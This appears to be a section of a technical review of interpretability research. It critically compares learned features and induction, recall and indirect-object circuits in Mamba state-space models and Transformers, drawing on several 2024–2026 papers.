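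### A report that only 5% of features transfer

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that seem to contradict the Pythia–Mamba result. It compares Mamba-130M with a Transformer and reports an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23, with just 5% of features described as transferable. The causal objection predicts this pattern, in which features look alike but work differently.

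However, the 5% is too poorly documented to be strong evidence against universality. The figures appear in a short passage of an appendix that doesn't explain how the researchers calculated the similarities or what made a feature transferable. The Transformer was GPT-2 Small, which has a different tokenizer and training text from Mamba, so architecture is not the only difference. The researchers' SAE also compresses 768 numbers into 230, while the SAEs in the Pythia–Mamba comparison expand their inputs. With so few features, each probably has to cover several properties, which makes one-to-one matches less likely.

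Mohan and colleagues also tested causal effects more directly. They disabled parts of each model's activations that they had linked to factual knowledge, then measured perplexity (higher is worse) on fill-in-the-blank questions. Mamba got worse on all nine kinds of fact, but the Transformer got worse on only two and improved on the other seven. For capital cities, Mamba's perplexity rose from 40 to 231, while the Transformer's fell from 121 to 79.

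The researchers take this as a sign that Mamba concentrates its knowledge in a few overlapping places. That may be right, but a model should not usually improve when it loses knowledge it needs. The Transformer's results could mean that the selection method, which relied on how Mamba updates its state, failed to find where the Transformer stores facts.

### A claim of 99.98% alignment

At the other extreme, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, by Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature in Pythia. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and the smaller Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, recording only whether each feature fired, not how strongly. For each Mamba feature, they looked for the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens where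 both features fire divided by the number where at least one does.

The best scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.411. The researchers called a feature aligned if its score exceeded 0.35, and 12,285 of the 12,288 features did. But even the highest score, 0.411, means that both features in the pair fired on only 41% of the tokens where either did. The researchers chose the 0.35 threshold after looking at the scores, and they acknowledge that they had no baseline for the scores expected by chance.

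A simple calculation shows why the baseline matters. Suppose that two unrelated features each fire on a share $p$ of tokens, independently of each other. Both fire on a share $p^2$, and at least one fires on $2p - p^2$. Their expected overlap is therefore about

$$J = \frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

| Share of tokens on which each feature fires | Jaccard similarity by chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
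| 10% | 0.05 |
| 52% | 0.35 |
| 58% | 0.41 |

If the features fire rarely, as SAE features should, 0.35 is far above chance, but unrelated features would pass the threshold if they fire on more than half of all tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues don't report firing rates, so we can't interpret their scores or conclude from this calculation that their matches are accidental.

It is also odd that no score exceeded 0.411, because single-token features should fire on nearly the same tokens in both models, and many of them matched almost perfectly in the larger Pythia–Mamba comparison. One possible reason is that Nagaraj and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so weak, stray activations could have lowered the overlap. The Pythia SAE also had 32,768 features to Mamba's 12,288, which the researchers note may have inflated the apparent alignment. Until someone adds a baseline, the 99.98% figure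 provides little support for universality.

### One dictionary for several models

Apart from the crosscoder, all the matching described so far starts with a separate SAE for each model. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature number is meant to represent the same thing in all four.

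The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. Its features also correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as features matched afterwards between separate SAEs. Wang and colleagues also matched features afterwards when they compared Pythia and Mamba, so their scores may understate what the two models have in common.

But the correlation is higher partly because the dictionary is trained to reconstruct one model's activations from another model's features. All four models are also Transformers. Ognev and colleagues can attach more models later by fitting a new encoder and decoder to the existing features, but attaching Mamba this way would show how well Transformer features can describe it and could miss features that only Mamba has.

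Training one dictionary on Pythia and Mamba together, with some features reserved for each, would be a fairer test. The two share a tokenizer, so this should also be easier than the existing experiments, which had to align text across different tokenizers.

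## Do the two models continue repeated text by the same algorithm?

Matching features between models doesn't show how each model uses them. Wang and colleagues also compared a whole computation called induction, in which a model continues a repeated pattern by predicting B after A B ... A. Induction suits the comparison because researchers had already worked out how Transformers do it, using two attention heads. Mamba has no attention heads but can also do induction.

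### One example in both models

In the invented text "Nadia Brook met the mayor. Nadia", if each word is one token, A is "Nadia" and B is "Brook". A model that does induction will predict "Brook" next.

In a Transformer, the first of the two heads is a previous-token head. At "Brook", it attends to the token before and adds a record of "Nadia" to the residual stream. The second is an induction head, which has to be in a later layer because its keys depend on what the previous-token head wrote. At the second "Nadia", its query matches the key of any position where "Nadia" is recorded as the previous token. Here, that is the position of "Brook", so the head copies "Brook" and raises that token's score as the next token.

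In Mamba, a single layer does most of the work:

| Position | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| "Brook" (B) | The previous-token head records that "Nadia" came before | Nothing that matters for the prediction enters the SSM state |
| "met" (one after B, or B+1) | No step needed | The short convolution combines "Nadia" and "Brook", and the layer writes the pair into its state |
| "the mayor." | The keys and values stay in memory | The state carries the pair forward |
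| Second "Nadia" | The induction head matches the record at "Brook" and copies "Brook" | The layer reads from its state with "Nadia" and retrieves "Brook" |

### How path patching works

Wang and colleagues traced the Mamba circuit by path patching, which replaces the signal along one chosen route with the signal from an altered input. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes A B ... A, and the researchers save its activations.
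2. In the corrupted run, it processes A B′ ... A, where B′ is a different token.
3. In the patched run, it processes the clean text again, but with one activation taken from the corrupted run. The change can spread only along the routes under study, and everything else keeps its clean value.

If B's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) falls in the patched run, the prediction of B depends on information that the route carried. If the logit falls by 8 and another token's logit stays the same, B becomes about 3,000 times less likely relative to that token.

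The researchers worked backwards from the prediction. They first replaced the SSM state just before the second A, one layer at a time. Layer 17 (of 24, numbered from 0) had by far the largest effect. They then replaced the inputs to that layer's state at different positions, and finally the inputs to its convolution. For the convolution's input at A, they used the corrupted text A′ B ... A, which changes the first A but not B.

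Each value below is the mean change in B's logit over 128 random sequences. Distance is the number of tokens from the first A to the second.

| Distance | State, layer 17 | State, layer 20 | State, layer 12 | Layer 17 state input at B+1 | Layer 17 convolution input at B | Layer 17 convolution input at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −9.7 | −2.0 | +0.6 | −9.7 | −9.1 | −8.3 |
| 16 | −8.1 | −1.8 | −0.5 | −11.3 | −15.2 | −9.4 |
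| 32 | −8.7 | −1.5 | +0.8 | −16.8 | −14.0 | −11.4 |
| 64 | −10.2 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −10.6 | −13.7 | −9.1 |
| 128 | −8.4 | −0.7 | −1.9 | −9.1 | −9.5 | −9.0 |

Replacing the state input at B changed the logit by at most 0.01, and replacing it at either of the two positions after B+1 changed it by at most about 0.5. The last column shows that the state stores B together with A. When the first A changes, B can still be stored, but the second A no longer retrieves it.

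Wang and colleagues describe every layer except 17 and 20 as mostly irrelevant, but at the two longest distances layer 12 matters more than layer 20. Mamba may use an additional mechanism when the repeat is far away.

The sizes of the drops are also less certain than their locations. At distance 32, replacing one input to the layer 17 state lowers the logit by 16.8, while replacing the whole state lowers it by only 8.7. Replacing one input should not have a larger effect than replacing the whole state, so the two tests probably used different random sequences. The paper gives no measure of spread.

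These experiments provide only limited evidence about universality. Wang and colleagues patched whole states and inputs, not SAE features, so the experiments don't test the matched features. They ran the experiments only on Mamba and relied on earlier studies for the Transformer. They judged the similarity of the two circuits qualitatively, and they list the lack of a quantitative measure among the paper's limitations.

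### The off-by-one motif

Mamba writes the pair into its state one position after B, although it could do so at B, where the convolution already covers both tokens. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif.

Wang and colleagues found the same delay in indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, a model reads a sentence such as "Priya and Tom went to the station. Tom gave a ticket to" and should predict "Priya", the name that appears only once. In Transformers, according to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), name-mover heads at the final "to" attend mainly to the indirect object's name and copy it. In Mamba, Wang and colleagues found the inputs that matter always come at the token right after a name.

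Three months before Wang and colleagues' preprint, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already reported, in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, that a convolution shifts names one position forward. Wang and colleagues do not cite that work, so the two findings appear to be independent, which makes the motif more credible. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also studied a different model, a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters, which was the smallest that did the task well, and used sentences with three names.

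In their model, layer 39 was the bottleneck. Its state took in each name one token late, either because an earlier layer had already moved the names or because layer 39's own convolution did. To find out which, they patched the parts of the convolution separately. Patching the part that reads the previous token had the large effect, so the convolution was responsible.

They could also control the answer through this position. They averaged the activations one token after each name, then subtracted one name's average from the input to the layer 39 state and added another's. This changed the model's preferred name more than 95% of the time.

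Neither team knows why the delay exists. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the part of the convolution meant to reach three tokens back is always zero, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code. If the smaller Mamba has the same fault, B+1 is the last position from which its convolution can reach both A and B. That would make the delay possible, but it wouldn't explain why Mamba uses it.

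### Small models trained on recall

Pretrained models learn many things at once, which makes it hard to tell which mechanisms an architecture tends to develop. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on associative recall alone in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*. Each model reads key-value pairs followed by a query, such as A 7 C 4 F 2 C, and has to answer with the value paired with the query, here 4.

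Their test runs in the opposite direction from the patching described above. They corrupted the relevant key, which ruins the answer, and then restored the clean activation at one position on its way into the second layer. If the answer recovers, that position held the missing information. These are the average probabilities of the right answer for the widest models, with 32 pairs in the text:

| | Attention | Mamba |
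|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Key corrupted | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Restored at the value | 100.0% | 5.4% |
| Restored at the query | 4.3% | 90.3% |

In the attention model, the first layer attaches the key to its value and the second layer retrieves the value. This is the two-layer induction described above. In Mamba, the information is already at the query by the end of the first layer, so that layer does both steps.

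Based, an architecture that Arora and colleagues class as a state space model, gave the same pattern as the attention model, so the contrast does not simply divide Transformers from state space models. Based alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention.

Mamba's one-layer solution depends on the short convolution. When the researchers removed it, or cut its window to a single token, the models failed to learn the task. Restoring the key's information at the convolution's output showed that, in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to any useful degree, the convolution had moved that information to the next key's position. In A 7 C 4, A's information goes to C, just after the value 7. This is the same off-by-one motif, here in models that never saw natural language.

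Arora and colleagues use two definitions of induction, and Mamba meets only the looser one. The stricter definition requires a model to store the key at the value and retrieve it in a later layer. Under that definition, one section of their paper reports that most state space models, including Mamba, don't solve the task by induction. A later section requires only two stages, an association and then a retrieval. Mamba meets this definition because its convolution does the association and its state does the retrieval.

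Mamba can also learn the attention-like version. Arora and colleagues built a second task from a random grammar, in which a key and its value may be several tokens apart, as in "Ann bought some tea and Raj bought coffee. The tea belongs to". On this task, Mamba without its convolution still gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%. Restoring the information at the value now recovered most of the performance, so the model had learned two-layer induction. The algorithm a model learns therefore depends on the task and the available components as well as the architecture.

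### Recall as a lookup in a compressed table

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, describe the retrieval step mathematically. In a simplified Mamba without gates or nonlinear functions, a convolution two tokens wide pairs each token with the one before. The state then adds up one table of numbers for each fact, where $k_n$ is the vector for the key and $v_n$ the vector for the value:

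$$h = \sum_n v_n k_n^{\top}$$

Reading the state with a query $q$ gives

$$h\,q = \sum_n v_n\,(k_n \cdot q)$$

If the keys are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and $q$ equals one of them, every term but one is zero, and the result is the value paired with that key. Attention makes the same comparison, but it keeps the keys separate and uses a softmax to concentrate the weight on the best match.

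Perfectly perpendicular keys would require as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary. Koren and colleagues found that trained models use shorter vectors that are only nearly perpendicular, which they compare to a hash table, a data structure that files items under compressed versions of their names. The cost is interference, because every other fact leaves a small error in the result. For a single query, they estimate the probability of correct recall as

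$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f+N}}-\sqrt{2\log V}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $D$ the width of the token vectors, $N$ the state size per channel, $N_f$ the number of facts and $V$ the vocabulary size. With 16 facts, 1,024 possible tokens and $D=64$, the formula gives about 97% for $N=16$ and 81% for $N=8$. Trained linear models follow the curve closely. Full Mamba models also fit it, but only after the researchers adjust one constant to the data.

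This circuit stores the key and value at the value's own position, without the off-by-one delay. With a window of two tokens, a single layer could not store them one position later, because the window would no longer reach the key. The circuit still achieves nearly perfect recall, and Arora and colleagues also found that a window of two was enough. Recall therefore does not require the delay, which Mamba learns when its window is longer.

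### Retrieval in larger models

The evidence so far comes from small models and simple patterns. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B is a Transformer, while Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B are from the Mamba family. The paper treats parts of a Mamba layer as heads, using weight tables like those of Ali and colleagues.

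All three models showed the same two stages. A gather head condenses each answer option into the last token of its line. An aggregate head in a later layer then uses those summaries to pick the letter of the right option. In a shortened version of Llama, one head of each kind was enough for 66% accuracy, and removing either reduced it to about 25%, the level of random guessing.

To test whether these stages were sufficient, Bick and colleagues removed the other heads from the two critical layers. They also blocked the remaining heads from every connection that the two stages don't need. They report that accuracy held up in all three models.

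The Mamba models did this less efficiently, though. Llama reached 98% of its full score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%. The Mamba models' weights were also spread more smoothly over neighbouring tokens, while Llama's were sharply peaked.

Llamba's gather and aggregate heads sit in the same layers as Llama's, but this is weak evidence for universality because Llamba's developers trained it to imitate Llama. Falcon-Mamba is a better test. Its critical layers (35 and 36 of 64) are close to the middle of the network, as are Llama's (16 and 17 of 32).

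Bick and colleagues acknowledge that their result seems to contradict Arora and colleagues, who found different mechanisms in the two architectures. They attribute this to Arora and colleagues having studied shallow models on artificial tasks rather than pretrained models on natural ones. Judging by the grammar task, a more specific reason may be that an answer option is often longer than the short convolution's window, so a Mamba model can't gather it in one step and has to use two layers, as a Transformer does. Arora and colleagues suggest a similar link between their grammar results and the heads in Falcon-Mamba and Llamba.

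### When do two circuits count as the same?

Whether the two models run the same induction algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes:

| Description | Transformer | Mamba-130M | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Predicts B after the second A | Predicts B after the second A | Yes |
| Stages | Associates A with B, then retrieves B by matching A | Associates A with B, then retrieves B by matching A | Yes |
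| Where it makes the association | At B | At B+1 | No |
| Layers | Two | Mainly one | No |
| Components | Two attention heads | Short convolution and SSM state | No |
| Memory | Separate keys and values for every token | One state of fixed size | No |

Wang and colleagues are right that the models implement the same algorithm for the first two rows. This similarity is informative because a model could in principle do induction without storing pairs, for instance by comparing the whole recent context with earlier passages. But a researcher who expected Mamba to have the Transformer's components, or the same order of steps across layers, would look in the wrong places.

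Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, proposes five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond:

- They have the same function, so disabling them has similar effects.
- They develop at similar points in training.
- They sit at similar depths.
- Their parts relate to each other and to other circuits in similar ways.
- They have similar weights.

For induction in Mamba and Transformers, there is good evidence only on the first, and the fourth holds only loosely. No study described here has compared when the two circuits develop.

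Trott's measurements show what such a comparison could look like. In Pythia models of four sizes, including the 160M model, heads that attend to the previous token appeared at very similar points in training across nine random seeds. The timing was also similar between sizes, although the heads appeared earlier in larger models. The study measured only where the heads attend and did not test their causal effects.

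In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) formally define two explanations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Whether two explanations are equivalent depends on the chosen level of abstraction. To test for equivalence, Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit. The score is near 1 if a model's internal activations are about as close to the other model's as to those of its own variants.

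Sun and Toneva first tried the test on hand-built Transformers that check whether a list contains each number exactly once. Programs that sorted the list in different ways scored 0.43 on average against each other, but only 0.01 against programs that counted. The score can therefore reflect partial agreement, not just whether two programs use the same algorithm. They have not applied the test to Mamba.

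They did apply it to IOI in two Transformer families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but only 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia, which agrees with earlier circuit studies. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* reports a similar split for comparing numbers. Qwen models of different sizes share a circuit built around a few attention heads, while in other Transformer families the relevant information appears much earlier and is spread over more components.

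Two Transformers can therefore solve one task with different circuits, so a difference between Mamba and a Transformer may not be due to architecture. Wang and colleagues used a second Pythia as the skyline for features, but they have no skyline for induction. To get one, researchers would have to trace the circuit in several Transformers and several Mamba models, and check whether the differences between the two groups are larger than those within each.
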